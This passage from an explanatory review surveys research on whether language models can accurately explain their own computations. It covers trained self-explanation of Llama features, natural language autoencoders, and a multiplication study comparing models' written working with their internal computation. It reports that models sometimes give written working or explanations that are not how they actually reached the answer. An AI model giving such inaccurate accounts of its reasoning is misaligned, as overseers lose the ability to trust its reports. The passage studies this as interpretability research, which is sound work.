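Even a positive result might not show that a model can observe itself calculating. The washing-machine preferences are stored in the weights and stay the same between choices. Similarly, a model could look up a stored fact about how it usually adds without monitoring how it added 36 and 59. To show that it monitored a particular calculation, researchers would have to change the method during that calculation and find a matching change in the explanation.

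### Training models to explain themselves

Models might give better accounts if researchers trained them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B: what a feature responds to, how replacing part of the model's internal activity changes its output, and which parts of the prompt affect the answer. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training.

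A copy of Llama trained to describe Llama's features scored 76 out of 100 on features it had not seen in training. An untrained copy scored 40, and reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58. Qwen3 8B, trained to describe the same features, scored 70.

Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77, so the advantage may come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The training also changes only the copy that gives the explanations, not the model being explained, so this is self-explanation in a loose sense.

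For addition, researchers could give a trained copy of Haiku the _6 + _9 feature and ask what activates it. A good answer would correctly describe one step, but the copy would still have to work out how the steps fit together. The training descriptions would also need to be right, since a model trained on mistaken labels, such as the "sum = _5" that researchers first gave this feature, would learn to repeat the mistake.

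Natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method from 2026, don't need labels. One copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in English, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. For example, "a sum where you carry the 1" might narrow down the kind of sum enough to reconstruct some of Haiku's activity on 36+59, but it would still be a false account of how Haiku adds.

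### Checking written multiplication

The closest thing to a large-scale version of the Haiku comparison is a study of multiplication. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. For 23×47, the partial products are 161 and 920, which add to 1,081.

To find out whether a model used the partial products it had written, the researchers changed one of them by up to 9. If they changed 161 to 165, a model that adds the written numbers should answer 1,085. They used the results to train a probe that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it follows its written working. They then compared the probe's prediction with whether the working was coherent, meaning that the partial products added up to the stated answer.

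| Model | Coherent working, used internally | Coherent working, not used | Incoherent working, used internally | Incoherent working, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 8% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 16% | 6% | 24% |

In about a quarter of cases, then, Qwen's written working was correct but apparently wasn't the source of its answer. Hong and colleagues attribute these answers to direct recall, but the test doesn't rule out that Qwen calculated the product internally by another method, much as Haiku adds without carrying.

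The researchers then rewarded a model for correct answers and for agreement between its written working and its internal computation. Agreement improved, but the model started to calculate the way its working described instead of learning to describe its old method. By contrast, on factual questions and questions with misleading hints, the same kind of training changed models' reports but not their internal strategy.

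Training could make an account like Haiku's true either by teaching the model to describe its two pathways or by teaching it to carry. A reward for agreement alone doesn't determine which happens. Hong and colleagues also required every model to use the long-multiplication format, so they tested whether models follow their working, not what models say when asked how they got an answer.

### Comparison with people

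Several of these papers compare models' false accounts with human ones. Singh and colleagues cite classic psychological research in which people invented explanations for their behaviour, and evidence that people judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels. Ferrara mentions experiments in which people did not notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. Comșa and Shanahan add that some theories hold that people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's.

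So people, like language models, can give a wrong explanation of a correct answer. This parallel doesn't show that Haiku's explanation arises in the same way as a person's, and none of these papers compares people and models on addition. Models are also much easier to check because, as Ferrara points out, researchers can set a specific representation in any model whose internal activity they can access and then ask about it, which they can't do with a person's mind.
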